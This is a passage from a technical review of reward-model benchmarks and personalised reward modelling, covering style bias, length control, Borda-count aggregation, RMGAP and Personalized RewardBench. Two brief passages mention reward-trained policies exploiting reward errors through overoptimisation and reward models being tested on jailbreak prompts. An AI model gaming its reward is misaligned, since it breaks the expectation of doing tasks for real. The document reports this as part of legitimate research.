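Some of these features belong in a correct answer. The names of Harry Potter houses predict the label in Ties, presumably because one question asks for them. Ravuru and Srivastava found something similar with reviews labelled positive or negative. Certain words predicted the label, but when the researchers edited them out and kept the meaning, a classifier's predictions barely changed. They argue that sentiment words predict the label because the task measures sentiment.

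Apologies in Safety are partly like this, since an apology is a normal way to decline a request. More seriously, each Safety item has one response that declines and three that comply, so a reward model that always favoured refusals would get a perfect score without judging whether any request was harmful. RM-Bench avoids this by including 157 harmless requests that sound alarming.

Using length to judge responses in Focus is harder to defend, because a response of any length can stay on topic or miss the point. The opening phrase in Math isn't evidence of a correct solution either. It may be a habit of one of the stronger language models that wrote the responses.

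A reward model does not necessarily use a feature that predicts the label. Elsewhere in their study, Ravuru and Srivastava tested two classifiers on a feature with an odds ratio of 10, and neither depended on it. A fair test for Focus would be to lengthen the chosen responses without changing their content, then check whether reward models still rank them first.

Until someone does this, the separate subset scores are more informative than the average. In Malik and colleagues' results, Skywork-Llama-8B averages 84.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general chat model from 2025, averages 79.5%. Without the Focus and Safety subsets, the averages are 77.4% and 77.1%, so almost all of Skywork's lead comes from those two subsets. Surface features could have helped it there, but it may simply be better at recognising off-topic and unsafe responses, and content filters may have lowered Gemini's Safety score.

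### Adjusting leaderboards for length and formatting

Leaderboards for chat models have a similar problem, because a model can gain votes by writing longer or better-formatted answers. LMArena addresses it with style control, which adds style to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds(A beats B) = strength(A) − strength(B) + γ · (style of A − style of B)

Here style means measurements such as length and the number of headings, lists and bold phrases, each with its own γ. The regression can separate strength from style because each model's answers vary in style from one vote to the next. The adjusted ranking uses only the strengths.

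Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, a log-odds of 0.41, and A's answers are typically one standard deviation longer. If γ is 0.3, the difference in strength is 0.41 − 0.3 = 0.11, and A's adjusted win rate is 53%.

Length-controlled AlpacaEval applies the same idea to a language-model judge, which compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. A regression estimates how much differences in length affect the judge's verdicts, then predicts the win rate the model would have if the answers were the same length.

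The main objection is that γ measures everything that goes with length, including useful information. Lamparth and colleagues describe length as a mediator, meaning that other causes can affect quality through it. If A's answers are longer because they explain more, the adjustment removes credit that A deserves. If half of the length effect in the example came from useful information, the fair win rate would be 56%. We can't tell from the votes which figure is right. A single γ also applies the same length adjustment to a request for an essay as to a request for a name.

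This is a good reason to publish both rankings rather than abandon the adjustment. The raw ranking shows which models people prefer, while the adjusted one estimates how the models would compare if their answers had the same style. A model that drops sharply after adjustment may be padding its answers or giving useful detail, and someone has to read the answers to find out which.

### Do high scores predict better assistants?

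*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports that, among the best reward models of 2024, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results when used in training. *UXBench Pro* (2026) cites the RMB benchmark's finding that pairwise accuracy is only weakly correlated with the quality of the resulting assistant. It adds that such benchmarks don't test whether a reward model captures the preferences of different users.

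Liu and colleagues compared the benchmark scores of four reward models, each trained on a different preference dataset, with the performance of policies trained using those models. The correlation with the policies' results in mathematics, code and safety was 0.55 for RM-Bench scores and 0.21 for RewardBench scores. The RM-Bench correlation had a p-value of 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, though they call the relationship strong. They used accuracy on hard pairs for mathematics and safety but on normal pairs for code, which could have affected the result.

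The results for the same four policies give some support for testing how reward models handle style. Reward models with higher accuracy on hard chat pairs produced policies whose scores fell less when an evaluation adjusted for length and formatting. Four policies are too few to establish a general rule.

Malik and colleagues had more data and found a clear difference between the two main uses of a reward model. For best-of-N, they had 113 reward models each pick one of 16 responses to each question from seven standard tests. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the accuracy of its picks was 0.87. They used a fairly weak language model to write the responses, because stronger ones got too many questions right for the choice to matter much. The correlation may therefore be lower for a strong language model.

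The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the same starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with each of 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. Nine of the reward models came from the same family as the policy and had been trained on similar prompts. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8% to 68.7%, but all nine resulting policies averaged between 59.5 and 60.7. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6%. Very low scores did predict poor results. One reward model, which the researchers had deliberately trained on reversed labels, scored 6.1% and reduced the policy's average to 38.0.

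The reward models with the highest benchmark scores produced some of the worst policies. Malik and colleagues built these reward models from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model. They trained every model in this table at the same learning rate, for a single pass through its data.

| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
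| Tulu | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9% | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9% | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu | Tulu | 60.0% | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu | 69.4% | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu | Skywork | 65.6% | 49.2 | 58.5 |

With the same preference data, switching the reward model's starting model from Tulu to Llama Instruct raised the benchmark score by 5 points and improved best-of-16, but the policy finished almost 6 points lower, barely better than before training. Both starting models come from the same Llama base model, so even a difference in later training seems to matter. The last row suggests that the preference data matters too, because the policy trained on the Tulu prompts and improved less with a reward model that had seen only Skywork's prompts.

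The evidence for the effect of shared lineage comes from only three Llama Instruct reward models and one policy. Malik and colleagues could not easily test models from other families, which split text into tokens differently. The researchers also don't establish why the effect occurs.

The Llama models' rewards had a smaller spread, which may be part of the explanation. A smaller spread has the same effect on training as a stronger drift penalty but doesn't affect best-of-N. The gap remained when the researchers repeated the runs with a weaker penalty (β of 0.0325 instead of 0.05), but this reduction was small.

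Reward models may also judge familiar text differently. Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank responses from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models do. Comparing several reward models on the same responses holds response quality constant, so it is a better test than checking whether each one scores its own family's responses highly. Fein and colleagues used a simpler correlation, which may be why they saw no clear pattern. The preference is slight, and nobody has shown that it affects training.

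*RRC* (2026) reports a similar gap between how well generative judges rank responses and how much they help in training. The researchers trained a scalar reward model and a generative judge from the same small Llama model on the same preference pairs. The judge ranked responses much better than the reward model, but using its scores in reinforcement learning improved results only marginally. The researchers suggest that a judge trained to compare responses isn't well suited to scoring them individually.

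These results fit Lamparth and colleagues' theorem that no score from a fixed test set can guarantee how a corrected reward will affect a policy. Developers can still use benchmarks to rule out very bad reward models and to help choose one for best-of-N sampling. For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues recommend that developers apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own starting model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

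## How well does one reward model serve people with different tastes?

Suppose that 100 people use an assistant, and 70 of them always want a detailed answer while the other 30 always want a brief one. A pooled reward model learns from all their choices, without information about who made each one. The detailed answer wins 70% of the comparisons, so the model learns to score it higher by ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

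The reward model's pairwise accuracy is 70% overall, 100% for people who want detail and 0% for people who want brevity. More data would not help, because no model that gives everyone the same scores can do better than 70% on this population. If the developer releases the assistant to a population in which only 40% want detail, the reward model's accuracy falls to 40%.

Training a policy on these rewards makes the outcome more lopsided. If the policy initially writes each answer half the time and the drift penalty has strength β = 0.1, the trained policy writes the detailed answer 99.98% of the time.

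The comparisons would look the same if all 100 people shared one weak preference and each picked the detailed answer 70% of the time. The detailed answer would then be a sensible default for everyone. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes that a single Bradley-Terry model treats differences between users as noise around a shared ranking.

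Some researchers allow for differences between raters by giving each one a reliability c, as Liu and colleagues describe in their survey for statisticians:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(c · (r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

A rater with a larger c follows the shared reward more closely. But there is still only one reward, so people who want brevity get a negative c and look like raters who constantly make mistakes. A developer who removed "unreliable" raters would remove that whole minority. Liu and colleagues argue that researchers first have to decide whether to estimate the average preference, a subgroup's, an individual's or a compromise that holds up across groups.

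### Pooled comparisons work like a vote

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. They prove that a pooled Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by Borda count, a rule from voting theory that scores each response by its average win rate against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons between all pairs, and a model flexible enough to give each response any reward.

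Training loss is lowest when the average win rate the model predicts for each response matches the actual one. The predicted win rate rises with the reward, so a response that wins more often must end up with a higher reward.

With only two responses, the majority's favourite gets the higher reward, but with three it may not get the highest. Suppose 60 of 100 people like a long answer best, then a medium one, then a single line. The other 40 like the medium answer best, then the single line, then the long answer.

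| Response | Against long | Against medium | Against single line | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Single line | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The medium answer gets the highest reward, although 60% of people prefer the long one. This may be a good compromise, since nobody likes the medium answer least. But the medium answer ranks first only if the single-line answer is in the data. Without it, the long answer gets the higher reward because it wins 60% of comparisons. The order of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses the developer sampled.

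Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also manipulate the result. If the 60 people who like the long answer pretend to prefer the single line to the medium answer, the medium answer's average win rate falls to 40% and the long answer comes first. A contractor paid per comparison has little reason to do this, but someone who cares how a public assistant answers political questions might.

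Direct preference optimisation has the same problem because it makes the reward implicit without settling whose preferences should count (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

### When a mild majority outweighs a strong minority

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. For the low-income minority, the information may determine whether they can afford to go. The invented numbers below show how much each group benefits from two possible responses.

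| Response | High-income users (80%) | Low-income users (20%) | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the grant | 6 | 10 | 6.8 |
| Leaves it out | 7 | 2 | 6.0 |

Mentioning the grant is better on average, but 80% of users choose the response that leaves it out, so the pooled model gives that response 1.39 more reward. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures this kind of loss by dividing the best achievable average benefit by the trained policy's average benefit. If the policy always leaves out the grant, the distortion is 6.8/6.0, or 1.13.

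A better algorithm could not fix this, because the comparisons don't record how strongly people prefer one response to the other. Suppose the low-income users' benefit from the first response were 3 instead of 10. They would still choose it, so the data would be identical, but the average benefit would fall to 5.4 and leaving out the grant would be better. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank responses correctly by average benefit from comparisons of this kind.

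Their proof assumes that people always choose the response they like better. In practice, people choose less consistently when they care little, so their choices carry some information about how strong their preferences are. If the high-income users chose the response without the grant only 55% of the time and the low-income users always chose the one with it, the response with the grant would win 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 100%, or 56%, of comparisons. *Distortion of AI Alignment* assumes that choices vary in this way, and its limits on the possible loss are much less pessimistic than those for fixed choices.

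*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes using how long people take to choose as well as what they choose, since a quick choice can indicate a strong preference. Its model assumes that all raters need the same amount of evidence before they decide, so a cautious rater's slow choices could look like indifference.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the pooled ranking matches average benefit when people's tastes vary independently and in the same way around each response's average. The grant example doesn't meet this condition because the low-income users benefit far more than average from one response and far less than average from the other, so their tastes for the two are not independent. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving more weight to strong feelings isn't always an improvement, since it could let the people with the most extreme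 preferences decide.

Anonymous comparisons can also hide which groups exist. Suppose people compare responses A, B and C, and every pair splits evenly. Half the people might rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, so B is nobody's favourite. Or all six orders might be equally common, so B is the favourite of a third of the people. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying such groups requires rankings of at least three responses. If a dataset records who made each choice, researchers can link each person's comparisons and recover some of this information.

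### Mixing two sets of instructions

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context using HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of preference pairs. Raters chose the more helpful response in half of the pairs and the more harmless one in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, without indicating which criterion applied to which pair. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful response.

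| Training data and method | Scores the harmful response higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness pairs | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness pairs | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The pooled model fell between the other two on jailbreaks. It had learned a single compromise between helpfulness and harmlessness, but the developer would want harmlessness to decide these cases.

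The last row comes from a model that predicts a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. The researchers judged each response by a score near the bottom of its range, which penalises responses that look good by one standard and bad by the other. Compared with the ordinary pooled model, this nearly halved the jailbreak rate but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points.

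A related version of the method can detect that a dataset mixes different standards by measuring how much of the variation in scores comes from the responses themselves. That share was 89% for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

Differences in taste need a different solution, because judging each response by its lowest plausible score would favour responses that few people dislike. In the opening example, everyone might get a medium-length answer, even though the assistant could have given each person the length they wanted.

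### Style as noise and style as the target

A reward model should ignore style in a benchmark where each prompt has one right answer, such as RM-Bench, but it has to judge style when two correct answers are written differently and people disagree about which is better.

Debiasing therefore can't make one reward model serve people with different tastes. If a developer removed all the weight on length in the opening example, the reward model would give the detailed and brief answers the same score, and its accuracy would be no better than guessing for either group. To serve both groups, the model has to vary the weight it puts on length with the person or the request.

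### RMGAP

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) built a benchmark in which the best style changes with the prompt. They took existing prompts for chat, writing, reasoning and safety, and used a pool of seven language models to write four responses to each. Each response has its own style, defined by levels from 1 to 5 for formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. The styles of any two responses to the same prompt differ by at least eight levels in total.

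A language model then read the four responses and wrote a new prompt to suit each one. In a set about armed robbery, one prompt comes from someone drafting legal documents and another from someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers. Zhou and Li added two paraphrases of every new prompt. The benchmark has 1,097 sets, with 4,388 responses and 13,164 prompts.

Each of the four responses is the right answer to one of the four prompts, so a fixed preference for any style does no better than chance. A reward model that always ranked the four in the same order would get exactly 50% of the pairs right and pick the right response out of four exactly 25% of the time. A model can score higher only by adjusting its ranking to the prompt.

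Zhou and Li tested 24 models, counting different ways of using the same language model as a judge separately. They also measured consistency, which is how often a model ranks the four responses the same way for all three phrasings of a prompt.

| Model and method | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B, scalar reward | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranks all four together | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
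| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranks all four together | 67.83% | 46.75% | 10.08% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, judges whether each response is good | 66.81% | 43.82% | 34.58% |
| Qwen3-235B, rates each from 1 to 10 | 58.08% | 34.61% | 40.01% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, rates each from 1 to 10 | 52.51% | 29.15% | 42.26% |

The best models adapt to the prompt, but when choosing among four responses, they pick a wrong one about half the time. Size doesn't help much, since a scalar reward model with eight billion parameters did about as well as a general model with 235 billion.

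Some of the differences between methods come from the test itself. Judges that rate each response from 1 to 10 often give two responses the same number, and the benchmark counts a tie as an error. This probably explains why Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got only 30% of pairs right with this method, far below chance. The judges that ranked all four responses together received them in random order, so their low consistency may partly reflect the order of the responses as well as the wording of the prompt.

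Comparing these results with RM-Bench suggests that learning to ignore style and learning to match it are largely separate skills.

| Reward model | RM-Bench average | RMGAP pairwise | RMGAP best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 70.1% | 64.7% | 42.1% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 67.3% | 45.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B (the newer V2 model) | 92.8% | 68.0% | 46.6% |

The newer version of the Skywork model scores almost 23 points higher than the older one on RM-Bench, but only about three points higher on RMGAP's pairs. URM almost matches the newer version on RMGAP despite scoring far lower on RM-Bench.

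### Does RMGAP measure taste or instruction following?

Zhou and Li wanted prompts that describe a realistic need without naming a style, but some are quite direct about style. The legal prompt includes a request for a "precise, objective definition", and the one about teenagers specifies a conversational tone. Anyone could match these prompts to the right responses, whatever their own taste, so the benchmark seems mainly to measure whether a reward model can follow a request about style.

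People often don't state their taste. In the opening example, people who want brevity and people who want detail might type the same question. A high score on RMGAP wouldn't show that a reward model could tell them apart. A low score is more informative, because a model that often misses a stated preference is unlikely to do well with an unstated one.

Also, language models wrote and filtered the prompts and responses, and people inspected a random 20% of the sets. Some prompts may suit more than one of the four responses, and Zhou and Li don't report how often people would pick the intended one, so it is unclear how far above 49% a very good reward model could score.

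### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from 2,830 questions on arts, lifestyle and society in LaMP-QA, an existing dataset for personalised question answering. Each question comes from a different user, and the dataset includes that user's earlier questions and a list of about five points the user wants the answer to cover.

The language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, a chosen one that followed the user's list and a rejected one that avoided it. Five people then rated the answers from 1 to 5, and Gemini rewrote any they found unsatisfactory.

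| Average rating, by subject | Chosen answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
| Covers the user's points | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

The rejected answers scored lower on all three measures of general quality, but the gap is much larger for the user's own points. Ma and colleagues therefore go slightly too far in concluding that the answers differ only in how well they suit the user.

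In the main test, the reward models received the question and the two answers but no information about the user. Gemini 3 Flash did best, scoring 72.4% on arts, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society. Skywork-Llama-8B scored between 66.6% and 71.9%. Ma and colleagues interpret these results as a serious weakness in personalisation.

The headline score seems better read as a measure of how far general judgment can substitute for knowledge of the user. The models had no way to learn whose taste they were supposed to predict, so an accuracy above 50% must come from something other than personal taste. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that many of the users' points overlap with what makes an answer good for anyone. In one example, the user wants advice on communicating with a supervisor, which most readers would also find useful. RMGAP avoids this problem because every response is right for one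 prompt and wrong for three others.

When the researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the user's list of points, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%, so the labels are consistent with the lists. But this task is easy, because Gemini itself had written one answer to follow the list and the other to avoid it. Inferring a user's preferences from their history is harder, and simply adding that history to the prompt made the reward models less accurate.

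### Can style alone separate the answers?

If the chosen answers had a recognisable style, a reward model could do well on Personalized RewardBench without using their content. Ma and colleagues trained two simple classifiers to detect such a style. One used counts of common function words, such as articles and prepositions. The other used answer length, sentence length, number of sentences, vocabulary variety and punctuation. Both identified the chosen answers with 61% to 65% accuracy.

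A score of 65% is well above chance and close to the scores of several reward models, although the researchers take it as evidence that style can't reliably separate the answers. On the arts questions, the function-word classifier reached 65.0%, compared with 65.5% for GPT-5.1 and 66.6% for Skywork-Llama-8B. The classifiers had an advantage because they learned from the benchmark's own answers. The result shows that style contains usable clues, but not that reward models rely on them.

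In a second test, of the reward models themselves, a language model rewrote every answer with different vocabulary and sentence structure but the same meaning. The accuracy of six scalar reward models changed by at most 2.1 points, so they probably weren't relying on particular phrases. The paraphrases may have kept other features, such as relative length, so the test is less informative about those. The reported accuracies also need some caution, because Skywork-Llama-8B starts at 62.0% in this test but averages 68.5% in the main test, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

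Word overlap supports the same conclusion as the paraphrase test. The chosen answers shared many more words with the users' lists than the rejected answers did, as expected if the chosen answers cover the points on those lists.

### Do its scores predict better personalised answers?

Ma and colleagues used six scalar reward models to improve a small language model with 0.5 billion parameters. In one test, each reward model picked the answer it scored highest out of 16. In the other, the researchers used the rewards to train the small model with reinforcement learning. A larger language model then scored the resulting answers from 0 to 1 against the users' lists.

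| Reward model | Benchmark average | Best of 16 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-Llama-1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-Llama-3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The small model initially scored 0.136. The reward model with the highest benchmark score produced the best results, which is the main reason the researchers call the benchmark a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy. However, the reward model with by far the lowest benchmark score came second in both tests.

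The rank correlation between benchmark scores and results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. With six models, a correlation of at least 0.37 would arise by chance about one time in four. Without InternLM2-1.8B, the correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90, but there is no good reason to leave it out. Two sets of questions from an earlier personalised benchmark had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14, but six models are also too few to establish that difference.

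The reinforcement learning results are also hard to interpret because the researchers set the drift penalty to zero, which lets the policy exploit errors in the reward. Two of the six trained policies scored lower on average than the starting model. The policy trained with Skywork-Llama-8B scored 0.361 on lifestyle questions but only 0.022 on society questions. Some of these differences may reflect overoptimisation more than how well each reward model captured users' preferences.

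### Reward scores where raters disagree

Both benchmarks define in advance which answer suits which user. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) instead gathered many people's opinions of the same responses. The researchers chose 50 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and collected 15 responses to each. Twenty-five people rated each response from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of ten pairs of responses per prompt. This produced 31,250 judgments, and people often disagreed.

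Jiang and colleagues then compared the average human ratings with the scores of six reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. The correlation was substantially lower for responses on which people disagreed most, and it was also lower for responses that people rated about equally on average. General language models used as judges showed the same pattern.

Some of this drop would occur even with a perfect reward model. Suppose individual ratings of a response have a standard deviation of 1.2, so the average of 25 ratings has a random error of about 0.24. If the responses' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.6, a model that predicted them perfectly would correlate at 0.93 with the measured averages. Among responses of similar quality, whose true averages have a standard deviation of only 0.2, the same model would correlate at 0.64. The lower correlations therefore don't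 prove that reward models are worse at judging these responses, though they may be.

Jiang and colleagues' more practical concern is that reward models give different scores to responses that people like equally on average. Even if the gap is modest, a policy trained on these scores can end up writing one of two equally popular metaphors almost every time.

A reward model that matched the average rating would prevent this, but it would still hide differences in taste. Suppose all 25 people give one poem a 3. For another poem, 12 people give a 1, 12 give a 5 and one gives a 3. Both poems average 3, so the model would score them the same, although 12 people love the second poem and nobody loves the first.

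## Can a reward model learn one person's taste?

A personalised reward model could give the second poem a high score for the 12 people who love it and a low score for the 12 who don't. It takes the prompt, the response and information about the user, usually a record of past choices. But one person supplies very few choices. PRISM's participants had a median of six conversations each, while a pooled reward model can learn from tens of thousands of comparisons.

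### Shared dimensions with personal weights

Many methods assume that people judge responses on the same few dimensions and differ only in how much they care about each one. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, write the reward for user u as

r_u(x, y) = w₁ · φ₁(x, y) + … + w_K · φ_K(x, y)

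Each φ scores one aspect of the response, such as conciseness or formality. A neural network learns these scores from all users' choices, so they may not match any named quality. Each user has their own weights w, which are never negative and add up to one.

Suppose the two dimensions are detail and brevity. A long answer scores 3 on detail and 0 on brevity, and a short answer scores 0 on detail and 3 on brevity. A user with weights of 0.7 for detail and 0.3 for brevity gives the long answer a reward of 2.1 and the short one 0.9, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that this user will choose the long answer 77% of the time. For a user with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, it predicts that they will choose the short answer 77% of the time.

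To adapt the model to a new user, the developer keeps the dimensions fixed and fits only the weights, as *LoRe* (2025) describes. According to *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), fitting the weights is an ordinary logistic regression, and a few dozen ranked pairs are enough. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) describes a way to learn starting values for the weights that need only one or a few adjustments.

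A handful of choices still leaves the weights uncertain. Lee and colleagues therefore estimate a range of plausible tastes for each user and make the model less confident when a user's preferred dimensions disagree. They replace the usual difference in reward, μ, with

μ / √(1 + πs²/8)

where s² measures how much the dimensions disagree about the pair, weighted by the user's weights. In the example, μ is 1.2 and s² is 7.56, so the predicted probability falls from 77% to 65%.

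Lee and colleagues report that their method has higher pairwise accuracy than a pooled Bradley-Terry model on three benchmarks, both for users in the training data and for new users. Only one of the three, PRISM, consists of many people's ratings of chatbot responses. Another, PersonalLLM, uses simulated users.

### A vector inferred from past choices

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) describes a more flexible design. A neural network called an encoder converts a set of one person's choices into a vector, a list of numbers that represents how that person differs from others. The reward model takes both this vector and the response as input. Training adjusts the two networks together so that the rewards fit the person's choices.

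The vector can affect the reward in any way the network learns, not only through a weighted sum. The encoder produces a new user's vector in a single pass, without any fitting. However, Lee and colleagues warn that when feedback is sparse, the vector can contain almost no information about the user.

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) tested this design on real users' histories from PRISM in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. It correctly predicted 58.3% of choices with a three-billion-parameter Llama model and 58.2% with an eight-billion-parameter one. Llama models of the same sizes, acting as judges with no information about the user, got 51.7% and 52.8%. This comparison overstates the benefit of the vector, because the personalised models had also trained on PRISM choices and the judges had not.

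The test is also unusually hard because Ryan and colleagues kept only prompts that seemed open to personalisation and pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed. On PRISM pairs without this filter, a pooled seven-billion-parameter model reached 64.0% for people who weren't in its training data, according to *PEBS* (2026). This figure isn't comparable with the one from the filtered test, but it gives an idea of how well a model can do without any information about the user.

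### A judge that reads the user's history

A language model can also read a person's past choices as text and reason about what the person will like. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes a judge that works from three past choices. This judge is slower than a scalar reward model because it writes out its analysis.

Ryan and colleagues' method prompts a language model to guess why the user made each choice. It keeps the explanations that help predict the same user's other choices, condenses them into a short description of the person, and selects the most informative past choices as examples. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge, adding the examples raised accuracy from 56.7% to 62.0% on Chatbot Arena and from 54.4% to 57.8% on PRISM. Adding only the description did not help this judge on either dataset, although it helped a smaller judge model. The Chatbot Arena figures have a margin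 of error of about four points.

The highest accuracy comes from an easier task. In *PersRM-R1*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter judge to read a sample of someone's writing and decide which of two texts better matches its style. They first trained the judge on reasoning written by a larger model, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for ranking a pair correctly, 0 for ranking it incorrectly and −1 for an answer in the wrong format.

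| Model | News articles | Emails and essays | Unfamiliar genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| General scalar reward models (three) | 65–68% | 68–69% | 63–69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B before this training | 77.6% | 75.8% | 72.4% |
| PersRM-R1-7B | 93.8% | 94.6% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, without this training | 94.3% | 94.3% | 93.7% |

This is closer to recognising an author than to predicting a person's taste, since someone who writes terse emails may still want detailed answers. The main test also covers only five authors. Li and colleagues created some of the matching texts in their dataset by replacing up to six words of a writing sample with synonyms. A judge could recognise such a near-copy without assessing its style.

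### Stable differences that are hard to measure

Chen and colleagues found in a regression on PRISM that length had the largest average weight, and they also estimated how much this weight varies between people. They divided each rating by the spread of that participant's ratings, so that people who use the whole slider don't appear to have stronger tastes. On this scale, the weight on length has a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation between people of 0.17. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers, other things being equal, and about one person in six has a weight above 0.40.

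These differences appear to be real. The statistic that measures evidence for individual differences was 103 in the PRISM data, but never exceeded 5.7 in simulated data in which everyone had the same stable weight. Habitual differences in prompt length don't explain the result, since adjusting for them left the standard deviation at 0.17. But a second method with fewer assumptions was too imprecise to confirm the finding.

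Measuring one person's weights is harder. Chen and colleagues split each participant's conversations into two random halves and estimated the feature weights from each half. Across the twelve features, the two estimates had an average correlation of 0.021, so the weights from one half of a person's history barely predict those from the other. This is consistent with the finding of stable differences, because when the researchers simulated people who differed as much as their model estimated, the correlation for length was still only 0.044. Half a history is about three conversations, each with at most four opening responses to rate, and a person's weight on each feature also changes from one conversation to the next.

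How long would the history have to be? Chen and colleagues don't calculate this, but the Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists use to work out how long a test should be, allows a rough estimate. If two sets of three conversations give estimates with a correlation of r, then two sets that are k times as long should give a correlation, or reliability, of

reliability = k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

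With r = 0.044, a reliability of 0.8 requires k to be about 87, which means some 260 conversations.

| Conversations per person | Estimated reliability of the length weight |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04 |
| 6 (median in PRISM) | 0.08 |
| 26 (median in Community Alignment) | 0.29 |
| 65 | 0.50 |
| 260 | 0.80 |

The estimate assumes that tastes don't change and that every conversation is as informative as one in PRISM, where the 50-word limit kept differences in length small. It is also sensitive to r. In simulations with twice as much variation between people, the highest correlation for any feature was 0.133, which would reduce the number of conversations needed to about 80. The estimate is for weights learned from one person's data alone, and the methods above should need fewer conversations because they also use data from other users.

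### What personal information adds to prediction

An imprecise estimate might still improve predictions a little. Chen and colleagues tested this on about 1,300 participants with at least four conversations each. Their pooled baseline, a linear model much like their regression, correctly ordered 65.8% of pairs from held-out conversations. They then added different kinds of personal information.

| Change to the pooled baseline | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
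|---|---|---|
| Requests and comments from the person's other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| The person's taste for particular models | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| The person's written wishes for an AI | +0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| Feature weights from the person's other conversations | −0.02 | not detectably different from zero |
| Stated priorities, combined with response features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
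| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| A better pooled model, no personal information | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

Adding the best personal information corrected the order of about one pair of responses in 770, while using a more flexible pooled model corrected one in 90. Even the gain from personal information is uncertain, because Chen and colleagues did not adjust for having made 12 such comparisons. Personal weights made the predicted ratings slightly more accurate, but not enough to improve the order of the responses.

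These figures apply to short histories and to models built on a dozen hand-made features. A language model could detect tastes that these features miss. Still, the result is a reason to compare personalised reward models with a strong pooled model. If a personalised model beats only a weak pooled model, a better pooled model might provide the same improvement without the user's history.

People's requests about length helped predict how much weight length carried in their ratings. For each standard deviation increase in requests for shorter rather than longer answers in a participant's other conversations, the length weight was 0.78 rating points lower, compared with an average weight of 5.56. The link also held when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations.

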